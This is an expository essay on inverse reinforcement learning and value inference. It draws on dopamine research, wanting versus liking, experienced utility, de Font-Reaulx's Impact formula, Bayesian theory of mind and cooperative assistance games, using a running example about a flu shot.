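The findings support de Font-Reaulx's distinction, since the formula uses reward and value as separate quantities. But Schultz and colleagues took the reward term as given. They listed access to a measure of reward among the things a brain would need to compute the error, and recordings of the error do not show where that measure comes from. They also pointed out that the reward value of a stimulus varies with an animal's internal state and past experience, so a reward function for juice would need to include thirst in the state.

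### What later experiments changed

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a review by Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), calls the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also causal evidence. An animal that already knows that a light predicts food normally learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because it already expects the food. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues showed that stimulating rats' dopamine neurons restores this learning, as if the reward had been better than expected.

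The same review describes results that a single reward prediction error, computed from a single value, cannot explain. Dopamine neurons that connect to different brain regions behave differently, and many do not track reward prediction errors at all. Some respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Several groups have therefore proposed that the brain maintains multiple value functions in parallel. Dudhabhate and Costa doubt that even this change will be enough to fix the theory, and expect researchers either to improve it significantly or to abandon it.

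One difficulty is that dopamine also responds to errors in predicting things that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions, even though such errors have no obvious reward term (r), and later also tracked errors in predicting reward.

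In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report another signal of this sort in mice. To get a reward, each mouse had to choose the left or right port depending on whether it heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the ventral striatum (recorded in seven mice), dopamine followed reward prediction errors. In the tail of the striatum (recorded in ten), dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and this rise shrank as the mouse's response to each sound became more predictable. The rise grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but an unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change it.

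The researchers then triggered dopamine release during the choices. This made mice more likely to repeat the action they had taken when the release was in the tail of the striatum, but not when it was in the ventral striatum. Their models suggest that mice need reward prediction errors to learn which action is rewarded, and that the second signal then stabilises the action through repetition alone. If Miriam's October appointments worked like this, an observer would infer a reward for them, but part of that reward would reflect only how often she had gone before.

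Some rats approach a cue that predicts food, while others go to where the food will arrive. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, the dopamine response moves from the food to the cue only in the rats that approach the cue, although both types have learned that the cue predicts food. One interpretation is that dopamine makes the cue itself attractive.

### Wanting and liking

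This interpretation grew out of experiments on whether dopamine produces pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that Berridge and his colleagues expected lip-licking, a sign of pleasure, to fade without dopamine. They destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the rats' striatum. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing all rewards, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

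Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward and its cues, and that other systems produce liking. Evidence from humans is consistent with this. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about rewards. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026) describes a taste test in which people with major depression reported wanting food less than others did when they first saw pictures of it, but liking it no less.

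People can also want something they do not enjoy. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of the drug and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) produced an extreme case in rats. A metal rod shocked any rat that touched it. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated neurons in its amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance. Rats in two groups, 45 in all, took about 14 shocks a day over three days, compared with 1.75 for control rats. In a later test, they climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and then took a shock 10 to 12 times per 20-minute session, compared with 1.4 times for the controls. When the researchers turned the laser off, contact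 with the rod fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level.

About 40% of the rats showed no interest in the laser when they could switch it on without the rod, yet they still took about 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for the others. This suggests that they didn't accept the shocks because the laser was pleasant enough to make up for them. Any reward function fitted to these rats' behaviour would make the rod attractive, though the rod itself gave them only pain.

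Some researchers reject the separation of wanting from liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents a theory by Edmund Rolls in which one specification of a reward, whether genetic or learned, makes an animal both work for the reward and enjoy getting it. This is simple, because only one mechanism has to evolve. Rolls's theory explains why wanting and liking usually occur together, but it is harder to reconcile with the rats that lost their dopamine. That experiment has weaknesses too, since lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure and such a large loss of dopamine also impairs movement.

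If wanting and liking can separate, IRL recovers wanting, because an observer sees only what someone pursues. For rats without dopamine, which seem to like sugar but don't pursue it, IRL would give sugar a reward of zero.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham did, but later used it to mean the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the older notion experienced utility and the newer one decision utility. They illustrate the difference with an amnesiac who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal decision utility for him even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced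 utility.

Ordinary memory can have a similar effect. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to do two trials, in varying order:

- In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant.

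The students then chose which trial to repeat. If they had wanted to minimise their pain, all of them would have chosen the short one, but 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication, 24 of 37 people did the same.

During the trials, the students had rated their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose it.

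Kahneman and colleagues explain these choices by proposing that people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If we take the rating at 60 seconds as the worst moment, the short trial scores about 8.4 and the long one about 7. A clinical trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, reported in *Back to Bentham?*, found the same effect. For a random half of the patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

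Explaining the students' choice with a reward for each second in the water may lead to a contradiction. The long trial is the short one plus 30 more seconds, so preferring it implies that those seconds have a positive reward. But Kahneman and colleagues doubt, though they did not test this, that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. If they are right, the same 30 seconds must also have a negative reward.

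An observer could keep a single reward function by modelling the students as mistaken. Most students said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, so they may have been trying to minimise discomfort and misjudged it. Their choices would also make sense if they were willing to suffer a little longer for a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues favour the first explanation because none of the students' comments mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They relied on the students' ratings and remarks, as well as their choices, to decide between the two explanations.

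Experienced utility does not fully account for what people want either. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply it only where a separate value judgement makes pleasure or pain a relevant standard. Someone who climbs a mountain in a storm may have good reasons that a comfort rating would not show.

### Reward and fitness

Natural selection favours survival and reproduction over a pleasant life, so the way people remember pain may not be as badly designed as it seems. Kahneman and colleagues mention that a rat's fear of a shock depends on how strong the shock was, not how long it lasted. An animal may only need to remember the strength to decide what to avoid.

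Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave a general account of this gap in 2009. They treated fitness as a score F for a creature's whole history h, and asked which reward function r would produce the highest average score if the creature used it to learn and act:

r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ], where h is the history of a creature guided by r

If a creature could plan perfectly, it could use fitness itself as the reward and do as well as possible. Real creatures have limited foresight, experience and computing power, so they may do better with a different reward function.

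Suppose a creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its fitness rises by 1 with each meal. If it looks two steps ahead, a reward of 1 for eating is enough to make it drink when thirsty, because it can see that drinking leads to a meal. If it looks only one step ahead, it sees no point in drinking and goes hungry. A further reward of 0.5 for drinking when thirsty gets it to drink and then eat, although drinking adds nothing to fitness directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto found a similar result in simulations, where the best reward functions for a learning agent took account of thirst as well as hunger.

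The creature's reward function therefore contains both an ultimate goal and a correction for poor planning. An observer who correctly inferred it would conclude that the creature finds drinking rewarding for its own sake. This would be true of the creature's motivation, even though evolution added the reward only to help it eat. An observer also cannot work out someone's rewards from what is good for their survival. Miriam's body reacts to a needle as an injury, so the shot has a negative reward for her even though it protects her health.

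### Rewards that people set themselves

Evolution could not have provided a specific reward for finishing a novel or proving a theorem. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed in 2019 that such rewards come from goals. In their view, people and animals compare their present state with a desired one and find it rewarding to close the gap, rather than receiving ready-made rewards from the environment. The desired state may be a certain body temperature or an adopted goal, such as getting a degree.

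Winning $1 feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. One explanation is that the brain rescales each reward to the range on offer. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) tested a model that instead adds to the external reward an internal signal for achieving a goal, such as picking the best available option. Across seven studies, this model explained people's learning as well as the rescaling model or better. This is good evidence that goals can affect reward, but where the two models did equally well, the data don't distinguish between them.

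Goals that people set for themselves are a problem for an observer who expects a fixed reward function. Suppose Miriam decides to keep a perfect vaccination record, which makes each shot worth an extra 2 to her. When she is immune to this winter's flu, the shot has a return of +1 instead of −1, so with β = 1 she gets it 73% of the time. An observer who had learned her old rewards would predict 27%. As with her promise to her sister, the observer could include the goal in the state, but only after learning of it.

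In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) objects that this view leads to a regress. If people learn their goals, that learning needs something to aim at, which the goals were supposed to provide. He also rejects the simpler view that reward consists of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury. On that view, science and love would be only means to such signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Rats do press bars to stimulate their dopamine pathways, often in preference to food, but people see comparable behaviour in themselves, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem and can resist it.

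De Font-Reaulx now proposes that reward signals are only evidence of what he calls basic value, the quantity that the mind represents as its target. He compares them to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to estimate an object's distance. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. People can also revise an estimate of basic value by thinking. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without tasting it.

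This differs from his earlier account, in which the evaluative response was itself the basic currency. It also weakens the objection to IRL, because an inferred reward function could match basic value even if it matched no reward signal in the brain. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and supports the theory more with arguments than with experiments. Without an independent measure of basic value, a defender of the theory could explain almost any unwise choice as the result of misleading evidence.

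### Whether the brain uses a single scale

Reward, value and basic value are single numbers in these theories. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not, at least by default, represent value as a number on a common scale. The activity of many neurons rises and falls with the value of the options in an experiment, but this does not prove that the brain uses a value to choose. The brain could learn directly which action to take in each situation, or use rules of thumb that never combine the pros and cons into one total. Miriam could follow the rule "have whatever the doctor recommends" without weighing a sore arm against 15 percentage points of risk. Some of her neurons might still be more active when the shot was worth more, for example because she paid more attention.

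De Font-Reaulx takes the opposite view, citing a 2025 work by Chandra Sripada for the claim that several lines of evidence point to simple representations of value that guide behaviour. Dopamine research gives each side some support. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) concludes that a one-dimensional signal appears insufficient to explain the full range of dopamine responses, but that this complicates the prediction-error account without overturning it. If the brain keeps several value functions in parallel, their closest counterpart in IRL would be a vector of rewards.

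The evidence fits a single reward function best when the task is simple. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly match the basic model in tasks it can solve, and that discrepancies appear in more complex tasks. One number may be enough to represent reward for a monkey waiting for juice, but researchers who hope to learn human values from behaviour are interested in careers, friendships and medical decisions, which are much more complex.

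### The reply that reward was never a brain signal

IRL researchers can reply that none of this applies to their work, because they never used "reward" to name something in the brain. On the "as if" reading, reward only has to summarise a person's choices. Even neuroscientists who study IRL can use the word for something outside the observed person's head.

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, 43 people lay in a scanner and watched others choose between slot machines that dispensed food as the "reward". One player shared their tastes and another had opposite tastes. The participants knew which foods each player liked but never saw what the machines dispensed, and they sometimes chose a machine for themselves. For almost every participant, a model in which people inferred what the machines dispensed explained their choices better than one in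 which they imitated the player. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex followed the value of each machine to the player, even when the participant's own tastes were the opposite. The results suggest that people use a kind of IRL to learn from one another, but they don't show what produces the choices of the person being watched.

The reply is a good defence of IRL as a way to predict choices, and it is consistent with everything known about dopamine. But anyone who accepts it must stop claiming that IRL explains motivation, and so must also abandon Ng and Russell's scientific purpose for IRL. For example, a function that only fits a rat's choices cannot show whether the rat likes the rod it keeps touching.

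This also limits what the model can predict. If someone put a warning label on the amnesiac's faulty toaster, he would presumably stop using it. But a model fitted to his choices gives both toasters the same reward and provides no reason to expect the change. To predict it, an observer would have to know that the shock hurts him and that he forgets it.

The 2025 preprint *What do we actually want to experience?* estimates how rewarding people find an experience by observing their behaviour in learning tasks instead of asking them. In two studies, the estimates were higher for pleasant images than for unpleasant ones, and for more attractive faces than for less attractive ones. This method comes closer to measuring reward in de Font-Reaulx's original sense, because it concerns people's response to the experience itself. But what people learn to choose can differ from what feels better at the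 time, as in the cold-water experiment, where most students learned from experience to prefer the trial with more pain.

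## Why a person values something

Miriam had a flu shot because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can assign +2 to being vaccinated and −20 to having flu, but it cannot record that she values being vaccinated because it helps her avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that utility functions therefore leave out information a machine needs to predict values it has never seen anyone act on.

### Values that nobody acts on

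De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour contains no evidence of this value. People care about far more outcomes than they will ever reveal an attitude to, and a machine that acts for them has to predict their attitudes to the rest. He calls this the value generalization problem. It would remain even if an observer had correctly inferred every value that a person's behaviour reveals.

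Statistics can sometimes fill the gap. Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy by comparing the listener with many others. But this works less well when a value depends on someone's personal circumstances, and there are no precedents for a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also grows with the machine's abilities, because a machine that could change much of the world, unlike one that only picks songs, would need to predict what people would think of outcomes they have never imagined.

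People make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because scorpions sting and the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's observation that a man exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values, which range from fast cars to the survival of the tiger, are more predictable than they look, because people value many things for their effects on other things.

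### The Impact formula

He turns this idea into a formula for the value of any outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes that o affects, according to the person's own beliefs. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

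The symbol ¬ means "not", and P is the person's subjective probability. The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't.

For Miriam, o is being vaccinated and x is having flu, with V(flu) = −20 and V(no flu) = 0. The first bracket is 0.05 × (−20) = −1 and the second is 0.20 × (−20) = −4, so the Impact is −1 − (−4) = 3. The shot has an intrinsic value of −1, which gives

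V(vaccinated) = −1 + 3 = 2

The probabilities have to describe causes, not just correlations. If people with weak lungs were more likely to get vaccinated and also more likely to catch flu, flu could be common among vaccinated people even though the vaccine worked. De Font-Reaulx therefore says a full version should use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which represents what would happen if someone stepped in and made o true.

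The formula can also overstate Impact when causes form a chain. Suppose Miriam gets the shot if and only if she books an appointment. The formula gives +2 for being vaccinated and −3 for not being vaccinated, so the Impact of booking is 5, although booking improves her expected return by only 2. The error arises because V(vaccinated) already compares being vaccinated with not being vaccinated, and the formula repeats that comparison. Setting V(¬x) to zero at each link fixes this. The sum should also include only the direct effects of o. Booking affects flu only through the shot, so a separate term for flu would count the same benefit twice.

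### Inferring values from other values

An observer can use the formula to predict values that Miriam has never acted on. If the observer knows how much she dislikes flu and what she believes about the vaccine, it can calculate that being vaccinated is worth 2 to her before she has ever tried to get the shot. Suppose a coughing colleague is about to move into her office, which would raise her risk of flu without the shot from 20% to 30%. The formula gives the move a value of −2, assuming she has no other feelings about the colleague.

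An observer who sees Miriam get the shot can also work backwards, inferring that she values being vaccinated, and then that she values something the vaccine brings about. If being vaccinated is worth 2 to her overall and the shot itself is worth −1, the reduction in her risk of flu must be worth 3. Since that reduction is 15 percentage points, flu must be worth −20. But the observer can only calculate this by knowing the shot's intrinsic value, which requires prior knowledge, for example that few people enjoy injections.

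De Font-Reaulx concludes that it should be easy for a machine to infer what people think of large catastrophes, because these would damage almost everything else they care about. This is convincing when the important effects of an outcome are all good or all bad for the person. It is less convincing for something like a drug that lengthened life but dulled the emotions, because the machine would need accurate estimates of how much the person valued long life and emotion, and would have to know what the person believed about the drug.

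### Impact and the Bellman equation

The formula resembles the Bellman equation, since both add an immediate amount to a weighted sum of later ones. But the Bellman equation gives the total expected return, while the formula gives only the part that o is responsible for. Suppose a recent infection has already lowered Miriam's risk of flu to 5%, and the shot would not lower it further:

| Quantity | Ordinary winter | Already protected |
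|---|---|---|
| Risk of flu with the shot | 5% | 5% |
| Risk of flu without it | 20% | 5% |
| Expected return with the shot | −2 | −2 |
| Expected return without it | −4 | −1 |
| V(vaccinated) from the Impact formula | +2 | −1 |

De Font-Reaulx points out that the expected return with the shot is the same in both winters, because it depends only on her risk after the shot. His formula shows that the shot helps her in only one of them. But the bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it, so anyone who has solved the Bellman equation for both actions can get the same answer by subtraction.

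### How much of the objection survives

The objection holds against a bare table of utilities. Nothing in a table that lists +2 for being vaccinated and −20 for flu shows that the first number should change when Miriam becomes immune. The objection also holds against a reward function that an observer fitted in a single environment, since that function may assign the +2 to the shot and nothing to flu.

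The argument is weaker against IRL with an explicit world model, in which the transition probabilities already link vaccination to flu. To find out why Miriam values the shot, an observer can set the reward for flu to zero and solve the model again. The value of the shot drops from +2 to −1, so avoiding flu contributes 3 to its value. De Font-Reaulx says that reinforcement learning with world models has the basic tools to represent these relations. He also mentions a version of decision theory, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, that can represent them. He objects to using utilities or rewards without the beliefs that connect them.

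One part of the objection still applies to common practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she prefers their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and chose them for her health. The paper studies the usual method of learning rewards from comparisons between clips. If people judge single steps partly by how promising the resulting situation is, then with unlimited data that links all the states, the method learns the value function plus a constant and treats it as the reward. The learned function would record that Alice likes vegetables but leave out her health.

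*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) addresses this problem by modeling each comparison with two unknown functions, the reward function and V(s), the person's estimate of how well things will go from state s. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it plus V at its last state. For example, a person watching a robot search a grid for treasure may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left because they wrongly believe that the left edge connects to the right edge. An algorithm that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer a reward for being on the left. The two-function model instead attributes the preference to V and leaves the reward at the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the reward function found this way ranks whole futures correctly, even if the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent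 the person's preferences and that the person judges each clip by imagining how it would continue.

This separates what Miriam wants from what she expects, but it doesn't explain *why* she expects it. To explain that, the observer needs her beliefs about cause and effect, which in her case follow from her reward and value functions. If flu has a reward of −20 and she values the state just after the shot at −1, she must expect a 5% risk of flu. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) generalises this calculation to artificial agents, recovering the transition probabilities from an agent's value functions. It proves that the answer is unique if the agent has learned to pursue a varied enough set of known goals.

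Nobody can observe a person's value functions this directly, and standard IRL assumes that the person's world model is correct. Several methods drop this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) jointly estimates the rewards, the true transition probabilities and the person's beliefs about those probabilities. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also infers rewards and beliefs jointly, starting from an assumption about how accurate the beliefs are likely to be.

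*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers people's beliefs from their behaviour in tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer their goals in new tasks. Similarly, an observer could offer Miriam bets on whether a vaccinated stranger will catch flu. Her bets would show how well she thinks the vaccine works, regardless of how she feels about being ill herself. Without such evidence, the observer may remain uncertain about her beliefs, since, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour only partly determines an agent's world model.

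The value generalization problem also remains, in a different form. A world model contains only the outcomes someone has put into it, and a model of Miriam's winter does not include scorpions. A machine can predict her attitude to them only if its model is broad enough to connect scorpions to stings and stings to health.

### Preferences as constructed from reasons

De Font-Reaulx's formula does not explain r(o), the number for how much someone values an outcome for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this kind of account leaves out much of why people choose as they do. They call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one option is better than another. People construct their preferences from reasons, and many of these reasons involve "thick" concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate something.

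Suppose Miriam gets the shot partly because her father is frail and she thinks it would be inconsiderate to risk infecting him. To predict what else she will do, an observer has to know what she counts as considerate. If she has a cold, she might cancel a visit to him, or she might think leaving him alone would be worse. An observer who has only a number for how much she values being considerate can't tell which she would do.

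An IRL researcher could make considerateness one of the features in a weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot in favour of this approach but have two reservations. A weighted sum assumes that people can always trade one value against another, which rules out incomplete preferences. Applying an evaluative concept can also require a complicated calculation. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it.

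They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: separate procedures rate or rank the options, one for each evaluative concept.
2. Commensurate: another procedure combines these judgements into an order of preference that suits the context, leaving some options unranked if they cannot be compared.
3. Decide: a final procedure chooses actions that approximately satisfy this order.

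For Miriam, health and consideration for her father are reasons to get the shot, and comfort is a reason not to. She decides how much each matters this winter, then books the appointment.

The three-stage model would be a utility function if every concept produced a number and the second stage always added the numbers. The model is more general than that, which makes it harder to infer from behaviour. An observer who sees only the booked appointment has to guess which concepts Miriam applied, how she applied them and how she weighed them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not provide enough information. They propose the model for research and don't test it against data.

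Some evidence suggests that goals have an internal structure that observers can use. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), Velez-Ginorio and colleagues represented goals as small programs built from abstract states, and this captured much of how people infer one another's goals from their actions. The same work recommends building IRL reward functions this way.

### How people infer beliefs and desires

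De Font-Reaulx wants to extend Bayesian theory of mind, an existing method for inferring beliefs and desires together. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to explain behaviour by what others think and want. The Bayesian version assumes that people do this with something like IRL. They imagine how a roughly rational person would act with various beliefs and desires, then work backwards from what someone did to what that person believes and wants.

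In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested this with animations of a hungry student. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck when he leaves his office, but he walks past it and looks around the corner of a building. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be around the corner, although that truck never appears.

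In the model, the student gets a different utility from each truck, loses a little utility with every step and sees only what is in his line of sight. He updates his beliefs as he walks, and his choices are Boltzmann-rational. The model calculates the probability of each of many combinations of initial beliefs and utilities, given his path.

Sixteen people watched the animations. They rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had believed was in the hidden spot. The researchers compared the average ratings with the full model and three simpler ones in 73 scenarios. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

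| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row is closest to ordinary IRL, which assumes that the person knows the true state of the world. Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting judgements about desires. The last model used no mental states, only weights that the researchers fitted to the ratings. It matched judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model but did worst on judgements about desires.

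In a second experiment, participants knew which food the student preferred but couldn't see the food carts, and had to work out from his path where each one was. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 or less for the other three models. This strongly supports the full model, because Baker and colleagues had not designed it for this task.

The experiments show how people interpret others, but they can't show whether those interpretations are accurate, because the student was a triangle on a screen with no real desires. The model also explains only part of why he acts. It can infer that he walked round the building because he hoped to find Mexican food, but it represents his liking for that food as a single number and doesn't explain why he likes it. De Font-Reaulx's proposal would add links between one value and another.

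### Language models as a source of structure

Baker and colleagues wrote the campus, the trucks and the possible beliefs into their model by hand, which nobody could do for everything a person cares about. Language models are trained on text about flu, scorpions and most other things, so they could supply much of this structure.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the instructions and pictures from several such experiments. The model wrote a small program describing the world and the agent, and a separate Bayesian program then inferred the agent's mental states. In the food-truck experiment, the combined system's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.75 for desires and 0.80 for beliefs. Gemini scored 0.23 and 0.01 when it answered directly, and did no better when it wrote the description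 but also made the inference itself. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, scored 0.45 and 0.52. The system worked only on simple grids, and the instructions had to state the rules and the possible actions.

Language models have improved since then. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that models released before mid-2025 failed all of the study's behavioural tests, while newer ones matched people at modelling what others know and believe. A separate Bayesian program may therefore be less necessary now. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the connection between a language model's representations of beliefs and its planning of actions is brittle.

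Some of the remaining mistakes come from missing links in the world model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that fails to infer that people can see through a transparent bag, and so is wrong about what they believe is inside. Stating such facts corrects many of these errors. An observer who didn't know that vaccines prevent flu would misunderstand Miriam in the same way.

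*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of which beliefs and goals to include in the model of a person. It starts with a simple model and adds mental states or earlier events if they make its answer more certain, with a penalty for complexity. It achieved the best results at the time on several theory-of-mind tests. But a more certain answer is not always more accurate. A model that left out Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine could assign a very high probability to her not minding flu.

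Language models can also suggest people's reasons directly. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that any two options differ in countless ways. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably prefers small classes, not names that come early in the alphabet. The researchers asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then had it condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. They used only these dimensions to learn each person's preferences from 20 choices.

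In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, the language model's dimensions predicted choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. A stricter comparison used the ten dimensions along which the options varied most, which a computer can find without being given any reasons. The language model's dimensions did better than these for dilemmas but only about as well for films. The model's dimensions identify what people weigh but not what it is for, so they don't provide the links in de Font-Reaulx's formula.

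Wojtowicz and colleagues also showed some participants what the program had inferred from each choice and let them remove anything that seemed wrong. For dilemmas, the corrections raised accuracy by another 4.5 points. For films, they didn't improve accuracy, but participants clearly preferred the corrected description of their tastes. People may recognise themselves in a description of their reasons even when it predicts their choices no better.

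## From inferred reward to a machine's objective

Suppose an observer has overcome every difficulty so far and knows Miriam's rewards exactly, −1 for the shot and −20 for flu. According to the normative claim, a machine should maximise this function on her behalf. The obvious way to build one is to use the inferred function as the machine's own reward function.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in this plan. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. Likewise, a machine that adopted Miriam's rewards as its own might protect itself from illness and ignore her. The remedy is to give the machine the fixed objective of maximising reward for the person, and to use observation only to improve its estimate of that reward.

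The other flaw is that IRL treats people as if they acted alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible gives a watching robot a poor lesson. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built both corrections into the assistance game. It is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a machine, and the next state depends on what both of them do. The reward also depends on a quantity θ, which stands for whatever distinguishes one possible reward function from another. For Miriam, θ is the pair of costs, 1 and 20. The game runs as follows:

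1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ, with probabilities that both players know.
2. The person sees θ, but the machine does not.
3. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did.
4. Both score the same reward, which depends on the person's θ.

Because the players share one reward, the machine cannot gain at the person's expense. The person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that, for the best joint behaviour, the machine needs only the present state and its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with private information.

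The model assumes the notational claim, since both players maximise a sum of rewards. It also assumes that the person knows θ and that θ never changes.

### Why the best performance is not the best lesson

An example shows why people should not demonstrate a task the way they would do it unobserved. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

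Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignores the machine, she makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth only 1. A machine that assumes people ignore it infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the machine infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own two items are then worth 0.02 less to her, but the machine's output is worth 4.1 more.

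Making one of each is worth a total of 51 across both turns, while specialising is worth 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the machine would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 500 random reward functions, in which a person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a demonstrator who meant to teach also visited the other good areas, and the robot learned the reward function better from the teacher. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to be moderately reliable. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the person had no way to show which was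 hers.

Standard IRL is therefore the right method only for people who behave as if unobserved. Suppose Miriam knows a machine is watching and wants to show it that the shot itself is unpleasant, so she declines every time she is immune. A machine that expected her to decline at her usual rate of 73% would infer a much stronger dislike than she has.

### Letting the person overrule the machine

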